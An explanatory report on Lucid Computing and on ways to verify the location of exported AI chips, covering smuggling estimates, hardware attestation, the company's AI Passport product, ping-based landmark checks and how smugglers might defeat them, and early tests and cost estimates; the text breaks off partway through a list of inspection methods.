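# Lucid Computing and the verification of where AI chips are

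## What Lucid Computing is and what it sells

Lucid Computing is a startup that sells cryptographic evidence of where AI chips are and what they run. One intended use is enforcing US export controls. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but the agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), often cannot tell where the chips end up. American companies design most of these chips, factories abroad make them, and a chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described this chain to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export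 terms forbid. BIS catches smugglers using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad, but these sources don't reliably show where a chip goes after its first export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, pointed out this gap in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, had identified it earlier.

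Smugglers usually buy chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, where the import is legal. They relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, gave this account in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The trade has continued. In *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through purchases by universities and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

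### How many chips

Tavenner puts the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000 and attributes it only to "one estimate". The figure almost certainly comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.09 million. In "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip, Epoch's median is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, arrived at a similar number, 452,000, but it is in H100-equivalents. Zakaria's count of physical chips was 378,000.

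Epoch's researchers used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. For the first, they added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false, and increased it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, they multiplied the number of gray-market vendors in China by the volume each one probably handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

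The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on guesses. The alleged diversions come to only about 157,000 chips, and two cases account for some 130,000 of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly that the missing 50,000 are in China. Any estimate above the alleged total depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch puts anywhere between 10% and 80%. "Hundreds of thousands" is a fair reading of the evidence, though the second digit of any estimate means little. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 2025 remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no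 evidence of any AI chip diversion".

### Attestation, keys and landmarks

Lucid's approach to this problem starts from attestation, a signed statement by a piece of hardware about its identity and the software it is running, which a distant party can check. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* sets out the chain of signatures behind such a statement. The chip's manufacturer (AMD, Intel or Nvidia) keeps a master key offline and publishes the matching certificate. It uses the master key to sign an intermediate key, and the intermediate key to certify a key unique to each chip, which it burns into the hardware. The chip then signs its statement, known as a quote, with its own key. Anyone who has the manufacturer's published certificate can follow the signatures from the quote back to the master key, confirm that a genuine chip produced the quote, and identify which one.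 The chip's secret key and the minimal circuitry around it are its hardware root of trust. Every later attestation depends on them, so a thief who extracted the key could forge the chip's statements.

The part of the statement about software depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When a program loads into a TEE, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if the program changes, and puts the hash into the quote.

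None of this gives the chip's position. For that, a verifier needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place that sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply rules out a distant chip. The verifier also needs a declared location to compare the result with. A chip registry provides this by recording which chips exist, who holds them and where they are declared to be.

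### Founders and money

Lucid has two named co-founders, Kristian Rönn and Greg Kollmer, who both mentor research fellows at MATS, an AI safety training program. Rönn, the chief executive, earlier co-founded the carbon-accounting company Normative and still sits on its board. Before that, according to MATS, Rönn worked on global catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. As an engineering student at Columbia, Kollmer helped develop a wireless sensor network that gives early warning of landslides, according to MATS's *Lucid Computing*.

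Most public information about the company's finances comes from an investment blog, Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). According to the blog, the company was incorporated in Delaware in December 2024, has a staff of fifteen and raised $13 million in a seed round. The investors include Juniper Ventures, Halcyon Futures, Lionheart Ventures (also a backer of Anthropic) and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund of Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

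It is unclear whether Lucid has received all $13 million. Nexithon writes that the round closed on November 4, 2026, but gives one investor's stake as 0.24% of the company "assuming the round closes in full". Both statements can be true if November 4 was a first closing, with more investors to follow. The investor, Acheter-Louer.fr, is a French listed company that sells marketing and imaging services to the property trade. In June 2025 it announced that it would reposition itself as a holder of the cryptocurrency Solana (ACHETER-LOUER.FR, 2025). Through a subsidiary, it subscribed for 28,550 Lucid shares at $8.756298 each, for a total of $249,992. If that buys 0.24%, the whole company is worth about $104 million, and a full $13 million round would be an eighth of that. Nexithon treats the valuation as an estimate because a partly filled round would change it.

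Less is known about Lucid's customers. According to Nexithon, the company says it has secured its first commercial contracts, and its revenue currently comes from engineering services and rented computing. Seldon Labs, an accelerator whose first batch of startups included Lucid, advertises that companies in the batch went on to close contracts with Anthropic and xAI. That claim covers several firms, so it is not evidence that Lucid sold anything to either lab.

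### The AI Passport, from model to receipt

Lucid's most fully documented product is the AI Passport, a signed certificate about a running AI application. Lucid Computing's *Lucid Developer Platform* gives an example of how one is produced. A customer types one command to deploy Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, as a chat service. Lucid's software starts the model along with three "auditors", programs that check the traffic for injected instructions, toxic content and compliance with rules on where data may go.

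The application runs inside a TEE, and the attestation covers hashes of the model's weights, the auditors' code, the surrounding software and the policy settings. When a user requests the passport, Lucid's verification server requests a report from the TEE. The hardware signs a quote, and the server traces the signatures back to the manufacturer. If the signatures are valid, the server issues the passport, according to Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs*. The passport format in Lucid Computing's *AI Passports* lists the application, the type of TEE, the active auditors, a hash of the software package and an expiry date. The passport carries both the chip's signature, which is inside the quote, and Lucid's own.

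Nexithon describes the passport as a receipt for each inference, or each time the model answers a request. Lucid's documentation instead describes a passport that lasts 30 days by default and can include a chain of receipts as evidence. For every request and response, the software signs a receipt recording which auditors ran, what they found, what the policy engine decided and when. Each receipt points to the ones before it, so altering one would break all the links that follow.

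Users can download the evidence and check the hardware signatures directly against AMD, Intel or Nvidia, without relying on Lucid. This is a strength of the design, but users still need Lucid's published list of expected values to tell which software a hash belongs to. Lucid also warns that an attestation does not show that the software is still running, and advises users to repeat the check. A customer who keeps the 30-day default may be showing users a measurement that is weeks old.

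The passport is much weaker when a customer's application calls another company's model, such as one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Many businesses use these models, which run on the provider's machines, outside the TEE. Lucid Computing then marks the passport "partially verified" and colors it amber. The auditors still check inputs and outputs, and Lucid still signs the log, but no hardware evidence confirms which model ran.

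The passport also does little to establish location. None of its eight standard fields gives a place, although the operator can add evidence labeled "routing proofs". Lucid Computing promises customers who must keep data in one region that "hardware proves execution location". Yet its own list of what independent verification establishes includes only genuine hardware, the software measurement, the firmware version, and the freshness of the statement. The list is more accurate than the promise, because a chip in Shenzhen can sign the same quote as a chip in Singapore. Evidence of location therefore has to come from the landmarks.

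### What customers can use now

The landmark network is still at an early stage. Nexithon Technologies lists it as a component of the platform, along with a Secure Chip Registry that tracks enrolled AI chips. But Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists location verification among the solutions the company is "currently developing", and the front page of its developer documentation offers customers neither a registry nor landmarks. Lucid also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open industry standard for proving which jurisdiction a processor is in. MATS invites fellows to study how the standard can fail and which of its guarantees hold on real networks, so those questions are evidently open.

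The passport software is in what Lucid Computing calls a private alpha. Access is by invitation, and features and prices may change. A browser extension that would let ordinary users check a passport on any website is "coming soon" for every browser listed. Developers without the right hardware can use a mock mode, which imitates attestation with software keys and provides no security. Passports created in that mode carry a flag marking them as mock passports.

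Lucid also maps its evidence to legal requirements, and an auditor writes a compliance status into the passport. Lucid claims to cover more than 36 regulatory frameworks, including the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and its AI Act, and Nexithon adds US export controls. Lucid is the only source for the number 36, which counts the frameworks for which it supplies evidence, not the regulators that accept that evidence. One of the research topics Lucid proposes to its fellows at MATS is what evidence a regulator would need in practice.

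Among Lucid's products, its computing rental service, NeoCloud, has the strongest evidence of commercial use, since the company reports revenue from it. Customers rent a cluster with verification built in. Nexithon sees a technical reason to sell the two together, which is that the strongest guarantees hold only when one operator controls the whole path and are hard to add to another company's cloud. If so, the product works best on machines Lucid owns, while export enforcement concerns machines owned by others. Part of the seed money is for first deployments with AI labs and data-center operators, which would begin to test the product on hardware Lucid doesn't own.

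### From where a chip is to what it does

Chip location is now only part of what Lucid offers. For its European testbed, Lucid has chosen to verify claims about where computing runs, how its owner uses it, and which model is loaded. The developer platform has even less to do with export control. It includes "Verifiable Agent Pods", which give an AI agent its own email address and passport and keep signed records of the documents the agent opens and the approvals its owner grants.

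Evidence of what a cluster ran would be relevant in cases that location checks can't address. A chip can sit where its export license says and still do work for a customer in China, because renting computing power abroad is generally legal for Chinese firms. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate for that reason. The same evidence would also help an AI lab show that the model it serves is the one it tested. Labs may pay for such evidence without any new law on chip tracking, and for a company of fifteen people that probably matters as much as the policy argument.

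### Chips that nobody enrolled

Lucid acknowledges a limit common to all of these products, which is that it "cannot verify what happens with undeclared, non-retrofitted compute". A registry covers only the chips that someone has entered in it. A cluster of unregistered chips sends no quotes and does not respond to landmarks, so nothing in the system would reveal that it exists.

The registry's usefulness against smuggling therefore depends on when chips are enrolled. If a chip is enrolled before its first sale and later stops responding or responds from too far away, BIS has a lead. If enrollment is left to buyers, honest operators will enroll their chips, but shell companies that plan to resell theirs will not. Lucid cannot fix this by improving its product, because only chipmakers or a legal mandate, such as the proposed Chip Security Act, could get every exported chip enrolled at the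 start. Even a mandate would come too late for the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch believes had reached China by the end of 2025. Some of those, including older A100s, could not be enrolled anyway, because Nvidia's attestation works only on the H100 and newer chips.

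## How timing and keys locate a chip, and how they can be deceived

Once a chip is in a registry, landmarks can test whether it is where its owner says it is. Brass and Aarne proposed this for AI chips in their 2024 report for IAPS. They borrowed the method from research on cloud storage, where customers worried that a provider might move their data abroad to save money. Such a provider has little reason to build special equipment to hide the move, but a government-backed smuggler might build it, so Brass and Aarne devoted much of their report to ways of cheating the test.

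### From a challenge to a distance

The landmark sends the chip a long random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with the key its manufacturer built into it and sends the signature back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Nobody can predict the number, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless. Only this chip holds the key, so a valid signature identifies it. A cheater gains nothing by tampering with the chip's own clock, because the landmark does all the timekeeping.

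The landmark then converts the time into a distance:

r = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Here r is the greatest possible distance to the chip, and the factor of one half accounts for the signal travelling there and back. Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to r. At the vacuum speed, each millisecond adds 150 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses the formula in this form. Brass and Aarne write it with the one-way time, which gives the same circle.

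Grunewald explained the method to Transformer with the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Singapore and the reply takes 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km, assuming the signal travels at fiber speed, or within 750 km at full light speed. Either way, the chip cannot be in China, because the nearest part of China, disputed islands aside, is the southern coast of Hainan, a little under 2,000 km from Singapore. If the reply takes 25 ms, the fiber limit is 2,500 km. Hainan and the southern edge of Yunnan province are within that distance, so China can no longer be ruled out. At fiber speed, the reply must take just under 20 ms or less to rule out China.

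The 5 ms reply still doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because a 500 km circle around Singapore also includes Singapore and much of Sumatra. Replies to other landmarks give more circles, and the chip must lie where they all overlap. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur received a reply in 1 ms, the chip would have to be within 100 km of that city, and therefore in Malaysia. In a later, more detailed IAPS design, the first landmark to reach the chip passes the chip's network address to other landmarks near the declared location. Each then pings the chip about twenty times and keeps only the fastest result, because congestion can only slow a signal and the fastest reply is therefore closest to the true travel time.

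The landmark's measurement also includes the time the chip spends computing its signature. If the chip is d km away and needs s milliseconds to sign, the landmark measures d/100 + s milliseconds and calculates a limit of d + 100s km. Each millisecond of signing therefore raises the limit by 100 km. The landmark could subtract a standard signing time, but a cheater who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip seem closer than it is.

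Very fast signing would make the method far more precise. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act in the House, gives an example in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted device sends a challenge to a nearby GPU (most AI chips are GPUs), and a signed reply within 10 microseconds proves that the GPU is no more than a mile away. The arithmetic is right, since light covers 1.5 km each way in that time, but a GPU at that distance would have almost no time to sign the reply.

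### What Lucid has disclosed

Lucid Computing has published less about how it locates chips than about its passports. The design for its European testbed adds a control module to each server. The module starts before the rest of the machine, checks the firmware and gives the server an identity against which "physical location is audited". Lucid's *Architecture Overview* includes a "sovereignty" auditor that reports a region and a confidence level, for example the United States at 0.95. Neither document specifies a timing exchange, a signal speed or a rule for slow replies.

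Lucid's landmarks probably work in the general way described above, since physics allows few alternatives, but the details that determine how easily someone could cheat are not public. One visible difference is that Lucid ties location to the server, while export controls apply to the chips inside it. An owner could remove the GPUs and leave the server in place, so the evidence about the server has to be linked to each GPU's own attestation. Lucid has made detecting an unauthorized GPU move one of the testbed's targets, and has assigned the attacks to an independent red team, whose job is to find the system's weaknesses.

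### Why a slow reply proves little

A quick reply rules out a distant chip, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is far away, because many other things can delay a reply. Internet traffic follows routes shaped by commercial agreements between networks, and these routes are often indirect. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to New York that passed through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A reply that takes 356 ms could have come from up to 35,600 km away. Since no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, the chip could be anywhere.

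A quick reply to a landmark outside China can show that a chip is not in China, while a slow reply leaves open the possibility that it is. Showing that the chip is in China would require quick replies that confine it to Chinese territory, and a smuggler can prevent those by adding delay. For export enforcement, reliable proof that a chip is outside China may be enough. Brass and Aarne consider the general problem of finding a chip anywhere on Earth unsolved against a capable opponent, but they think chipmakers could soon start on the narrower problem of showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country.

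Their example shows how much the result depends on where the landmarks are. A Japanese company puts a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, 400 km away. Using real network measurements, they calculate a distance limit of 933 km and conclude that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the limit grows to 4,848 km and the case calls for investigation. The 933 km limit only narrowly excludes China, whose northeastern corner is about 960 km from Osaka, so a slightly busier network would have left an honest owner under suspicion.

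### Why not GPS

Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within about 3 meters in good conditions. But a GPS receiver calculates its own position and reports it, so the verifier has to trust both the signals that reached the receiver and the report. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin steered an $80 million yacht off course this way without its instruments registering anything wrong. Brass and Aarne cite another team that built a working attack for about $200. In ping-based location verification, the landmark takes the measurement, so the verifier doesn't have to trust what the chip's owner says about its position.

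GPS signals also often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers noted. Some receivers can resist imitation signals, but they usually need extra antennas or sensors that would be hard to fit on a chip, and encrypted signals are mostly reserved for armed forces. The later IAPS design still gives satellites a supporting role. Europe's Galileo system now broadcasts signals that a receiver can authenticate, and data centers close to a restricted border could install antennas for them.

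Internet addresses are no better as the main evidence, because an owner can route traffic through an intermediary and appear to be in another country. A mismatch between the address and the timing may still be a useful clue.

### Deceiving the clock

The easiest way to interfere with the timing is to add delay. This works well against a system that tries to pinpoint a machine. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment in which Gill and colleagues moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Added delay doesn't help against a system that only checks whether a chip could be in China, because it enlarges the circle of possible locations, and a larger circle can't rule China out. The verifier sets a maximum reply time and treats a slower reply, or none, as a reason to look further. Sending traffic through a VPN or other intermediary usually adds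 delay too, and so fails the same test.

In principle this is a complete answer, since no amount of delay can produce a false "no". In practice, the problem becomes one of false alarms rather than deception. AI Frontiers suggested that a delayed chip would have a suspiciously broad range of possible locations, potentially the whole globe. But a compliant chip on a bad network would too, so the warning is useful only if compliant chips rarely set it off. That requires nearby landmarks and repeated measurements. IAPS would flag a chip only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days.

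A cheater gains more from a signal that travels faster than the verifier expects, because the chip then looks closer than it is. The risk depends on how the landmark converts time into distance. In the later IAPS design, landmarks ping one another over known distances to produce a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay. About 95% of the measured pairs fall under the curve. The resulting circles are smaller, which helps near borders, but they are based on normal internet behavior rather than a physical limit. A signal on a private fiber line with little traffic and a direct route can travel faster than the curve assumes. Brass and Aarne doubt that renting such a line would much hinder a serious smuggler.

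A private line cannot carry a signal faster than the plain fiber formula allows, because the formula already assumes a straight cable and no waiting. Only a signal sent through air or space could be faster, and Brass and Aarne regard this as much harder because the signal loses time whenever it switches between fiber and radio or laser. If the verifier instead assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light, physics rules out any faster route, including ones nobody has built yet.

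The strict limit causes more false alarms. In the Tokyo example, it grows from 933 km to about 1,400 km, just far enough to reach Shanghai, so the honest chip fails. A landmark there in Tokyo would fix this. After experiments with real network times, Brass and Aarne thought that the strict limit might fail to clear an honest chip in more than half of cases. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives a sense of how close landmarks would generally have to be. In its example, the strict limit requires a reply within 6 ms, which corresponds to a border about 900 km away. The author assumes a slow network that needs 0.03 ms per kilometer, six times the ideal for fiber, and finds that the landmark must then be within 100 km of the chip.

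Even a well-placed landmark may not be enough near a border. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Under the strict limit, a landmark in Gdańsk could confirm that a chip was outside Russia only if the chip replied within two thirds of a millisecond, including signing time. Malaysia is an easier case because it is far from China.

### Deceiving the identity check

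A smuggler might instead ship the chip to China and leave another machine at the declared address to reply in its place. Without the chip's key, the stand-in cannot sign the landmark's number. It can forward the number to the real chip and pass the signature back, but the trip to China and back makes the reply exceed the time limit. Requiring the chip's signature therefore fully defeats stand-ins, as long as the chip itself signs during the timed exchange and nobody else has its key.

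The first condition is hard to meet because most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor, the CPU, handles it for them. If a CPU in Malaysia could use the credentials of a GPU in China, the landmark would be timing the CPU instead of the GPU. IAPS therefore requires that the CPU only relay messages the GPU has signed, and that it be unable to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Newer products that place the CPU and GPU together make them harder to separate.

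Sources disagree about whether the chip's private key can be extracted. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls it "unextractable". In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that Nvidia does not design its confidential-computing features to withstand advanced attacks by someone who physically holds the chip, and that specialized laboratory equipment might be able to recover the key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute wrote in AI Frontiers that removing the key would be difficult and require highly specialized tools, because it is very small and on the chip itself, but that this might not deter a motivated attacker.

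Calling the key "unextractable" is too strong, because the smuggler owns the chip and can take it apart. Tee and Happel give no case of anyone extracting the key from an Nvidia AI chip, but doing so would defeat the whole protocol. The smuggler could load the key into a stand-in at the declared address, and the stand-in would sign promptly and pass every test. Giving each chip its own key offers some protection, because someone diverting 10,000 chips would have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times and would probably ruin some of the chips.

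Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a GPU fingerprint, a pattern of tiny manufacturing differences that software can measure. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer runs a test program on it with many random starting values and records the results. Later, a landmark sends one of those values, and the chip has to reproduce the result. The landmark never uses a value twice, because otherwise the owner could store the result and replay it after moving the chip.

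One run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal in fiber to reach a point 290,000 km away and return. The landmark therefore has to subtract the expected computing time, and any uncertainty in that time becomes uncertainty about distance. A variation of 1%, or 29 ms, amounts to 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might also speed up the program, or simulate the chip well enough not to need it, and that red teams would have to attack the method repeatedly to rule this out. For now, fingerprints make a stand-in more expensive to build but don't rule one out.

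Alpay and Alpay also fingerprint the GPU by mapping how long each part of it takes to reach different parts of its memory. They write that this closes the gap that stand-ins exploit, but that claim goes further than their design supports. In one of their main tests, outside servers timed replies from a network port on the host machine, while a separate program running on the GPU produced the fingerprint. A quick reply from the host does not prove that the GPU is next to it. Elsewhere they are more cautious, calling the guarantee "not tamper-proof" and saying that it relies on cooperative hosts.

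Another defense is to make the hardware harder to open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. Trying to extract the key or interfere with the location check would disable the chip, for example by making it destroy itself. Development would take an estimated one to two years, followed by another year for mass production and retrofitting existing chips. Lucid's control module derives its signing keys from manufacturing variations, and Lucid's *Technical Glossary* states that nobody can extract the keys without destroying the device. Even if that is true, it protects the module's keys and not the GPU's.

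The value of these partial defenses depends on the attacker. Brass and Aarne expect an imperfect system to stop companies that fear being caught. They think it would probably also deter shell companies that want to stay hidden, since a deception has to work every time a landmark checks the chip. A government that doesn't mind discovery would pay more to get around it. They compare the system to a spam filter, which people keep even though some spam gets through.

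### Corrupted landmarks and silent chips

The landmarks are ordinary servers, and an attacker who took control of one could make it report false times. If one quick reply is enough to clear a chip, the attacker needs to control only one landmark to clear it falsely. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

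The later IAPS design combines measurements in a way that tolerates a limited share of false ones, and it can run each landmark's software in a TEE to show that nobody has altered it. A landmark inside China would help to pinpoint chips there, but Chinese agencies could gain physical access to it. Enforcing export controls doesn't require one, because landmarks in permitted countries can confirm that chips are there. These measures work only while most landmarks remain trustworthy, so they make corruption harder but not impossible.

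Better timing cannot locate a chip that is switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so a chip in shipping or storage cannot answer a challenge. This is a serious gap, because the shell companies that pass chips on to China never need to plug them in.

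If a registry set a deadline for a chip's first connection, a missing reply would become a warning, but it might come months late and wouldn't show where the chip went. Honest owners' chips may also fail to reply, because most firewalls block landmarks' pings until the owner changes the settings, and because owners keep spares and retire old machines. IAPS would have owners report resales and retirements to reduce the confusion. For chips that are switched off, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a physical check in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office.

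Brass and Aarne also consider chips that stop working, or slow down, unless a landmark has recently confirmed their location. A smuggler could then no longer gain by leaving location checks unanswered. But the chip would need its own reliable clock to determine whether its last confirmation had expired, and every false alarm could shut down a customer's machine. IAPS would allow such a lock only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security.

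## What tests and cost simulations have found

IAPS wanted thorough testing before failed location checks could shut down chips. Little such testing has happened so far, and one of the earliest tests on AI chips is barely documented. Transformer reported in 2025 that a demonstration of ping-based location verification on Nvidia H100s had succeeded. Its landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's servers. Transformer didn't name the builder or give a measured accuracy. Lucid already existed by then, but nothing in the article connects the company to the demonstration.

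If the report is right, ordinary rented servers can time an H100's signed replies, so nobody has to build landmarks from scratch. But a Cloud Run customer chooses a region, not a building, and any error in a landmark's position shifts the circle around it. Google's cloud also has a private backbone, and IAPS advises against placing landmarks in data centers that send traffic over one because the detour can add delay.

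IAPS took its accuracy figures from studies of ordinary internet machines. Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines in Europe with a median error under 100 km, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500. Sheng and colleagues (2024) reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Up to half the machines could still have been off by more than 100 km, and both regions have unusually dense networks. Indirect routes are more of a problem in countries with less infrastructure, so IAPS treats accuracy in the countries that matter as still to be measured.

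### Locating rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay came closer to a real test in June 2026. They took the position of a customer who rents a GPU over the internet and wants to know whether it is where the provider says. They made three location measurements, and each time they checked the provider's claimed site and a list of false sites against the circles.

| Machine | Landmarks with usable times | Radius of tightest circle | False sites rejected |
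|---|---|---|---|
| Host in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The Sofia measurement could do little more than identify the continent. Alpay and Alpay tried 48 servers at known places and got times for 30 of them. Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia, still passed as a possible location. They ruled it out with other evidence, including that the host's internet address belonged to a Bulgarian telecom company, but a dishonest owner could fake that. The count of "9 of 11" looks like a mistake, because one of the eleven places on the published list is Sofia itself. The test therefore rejected nine of ten false sites.

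For the other two machines, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices that volunteers keep in homes and offices. The B200's host ignored ordinary pings, so the devices timed connections to one of its open network ports. Of the 169 devices that got a response, one recorded a time of less than a millisecond, though its registered position was much too far away for that. Its owner had presumably registered the wrong place. The software discarded this device because it contradicted the rest, and the remaining 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center. They could place the V100 only within 270 km of its claimed site, mainly because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

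The 79 km circle is firmer evidence than the 44 km figure. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 ms, which at 100 km per millisecond puts the host within 79 km of it. The 44 km figure depends on how the software combined 168 measurements, and it is the distance from the site the provider claimed, which nobody checked independently. Rejecting cities on other continents is easy when the tightest circle has a radius of 79 km. A harder test would have included a false site just across a border.

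A check on smuggled chips would also be slower than these tests, which timed replies from the host's network port and not from the GPU. If the GPU had needed 5 ms to sign the challenge, the B200's circle would have grown from 79 km to 579 km. A circle that size would still be enough to show that a chip in Malaysia was outside China, but not that one near the Chinese border was.

The providers had no known reason to misstate where their machines were, and Alpay and Alpay did not use a relay or a stand-in to test whether the method would catch a false claim. Their results are good evidence that ordinary internet timing can confirm an honest claim to within a few hundred kilometers where landmarks are dense, but smuggling cases would involve dishonest claims, often in places with fewer landmarks.

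### Telling one chip from another

In their second set of measurements, Alpay and Alpay tested whether memory delays can identify a GPU. Their map of these delays was very stable, and the typical delay on an RTX 5090 varied by only 0.09 clock cycles over six hours at full load. They then took 358 sets of timings, one for each processing unit on the RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, and assigned every set to the correct chip.

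That perfect score came from an easy test, because the two GPUs are different products. The first has 170 active processing units and the second has 188, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting. A smuggler could replace an H200 with another H200, and Alpay and Alpay concede that their result doesn't cover this case. They cite earlier work by others that does. Their measurements are more useful for catching a cheaper model sold as an expensive one. For example, the B200, unlike the V100, consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and a request that crosses between them takes about 308 cycles instead of 278.

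Tee and Happel tested the harder case in May 2026, using 24 GPUs of the same model, the H200, rented through the marketplace vast.ai. In their program, the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so differs slightly from chip to chip. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two starting values, 480 runs in total. Eight of the ten runs served as the chip's record, and the other two simulated a later check.

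A single later run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised the figure to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. The data are therefore still compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 mistaken results in every round of checks on a registry of 100,000 chips.

The scoring also differs from what a landmark would have to do. Tee and Happel counted a run as correct if its closest match among the 24 recorded chips was the right one. In a real check, the verifier has the record of the expected chip and needs a cut-off to decide whether the reply is close enough to it. An impostor might be a chip that nobody ever recorded. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differ a lot, so a strict cut-off would fail some genuine chips, while a loose one might let impostors through. They have not yet shown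 that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes of temperature, all of which a chip goes through between the factory and its first check.

The experiment did not measure location. Doing so would be difficult because the program runs for so long that a 1% variation in its running time creates a distance error of 2,900 km. To keep this error below 500 km, a verifier would have to predict the running time to within 5 ms, or about 0.17%. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varied, so it's unclear how close the method is to that precision. They have shown that software can probably tell identical GPUs apart, but the program needs to become much faster or steadier before it can help locate them.

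### What a landmark network would cost

The usual cost figures come from the 2024 IAPS report, which estimated that a whole software-based system would cost less than $1 million "to set up and maintain for several years". People often quote that figure as the price of a firmware update, as Transformer did. Transformer also gave a second IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

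These two estimates can't be for the same system. At $25,000 per landmark per year, $1 million would pay for about 13 landmarks over three years, with nothing left for the software. The lower figure might fit a small trial or landmarks on very cheap rented servers. The higher figure is the better guide for a worldwide network. AI Frontiers likewise wrote that good accuracy worldwide would need fewer than 500 landmarks, and that a network concentrated around likely smuggling routes could be smaller.

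Even the higher figure is low compared with the value of the chips. For 100,000 exported chips, $12.5 million a year is $125 per chip. AI Frontiers described a case in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or around $37,000 per chip. The estimates are more than two years old and leave out the staff who would follow up warnings, who could easily cost more than the servers. But the price estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor before the landmarks themselves became too expensive.

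### Pings against inspections

Whether the money would be better spent on inspectors is a separate matter, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied it in the most detail. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the center's report, *Tracking AI Chips*, in 2026, and Feldgoise explained it in the interview with Tavenner. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then compared five categories of method:

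- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

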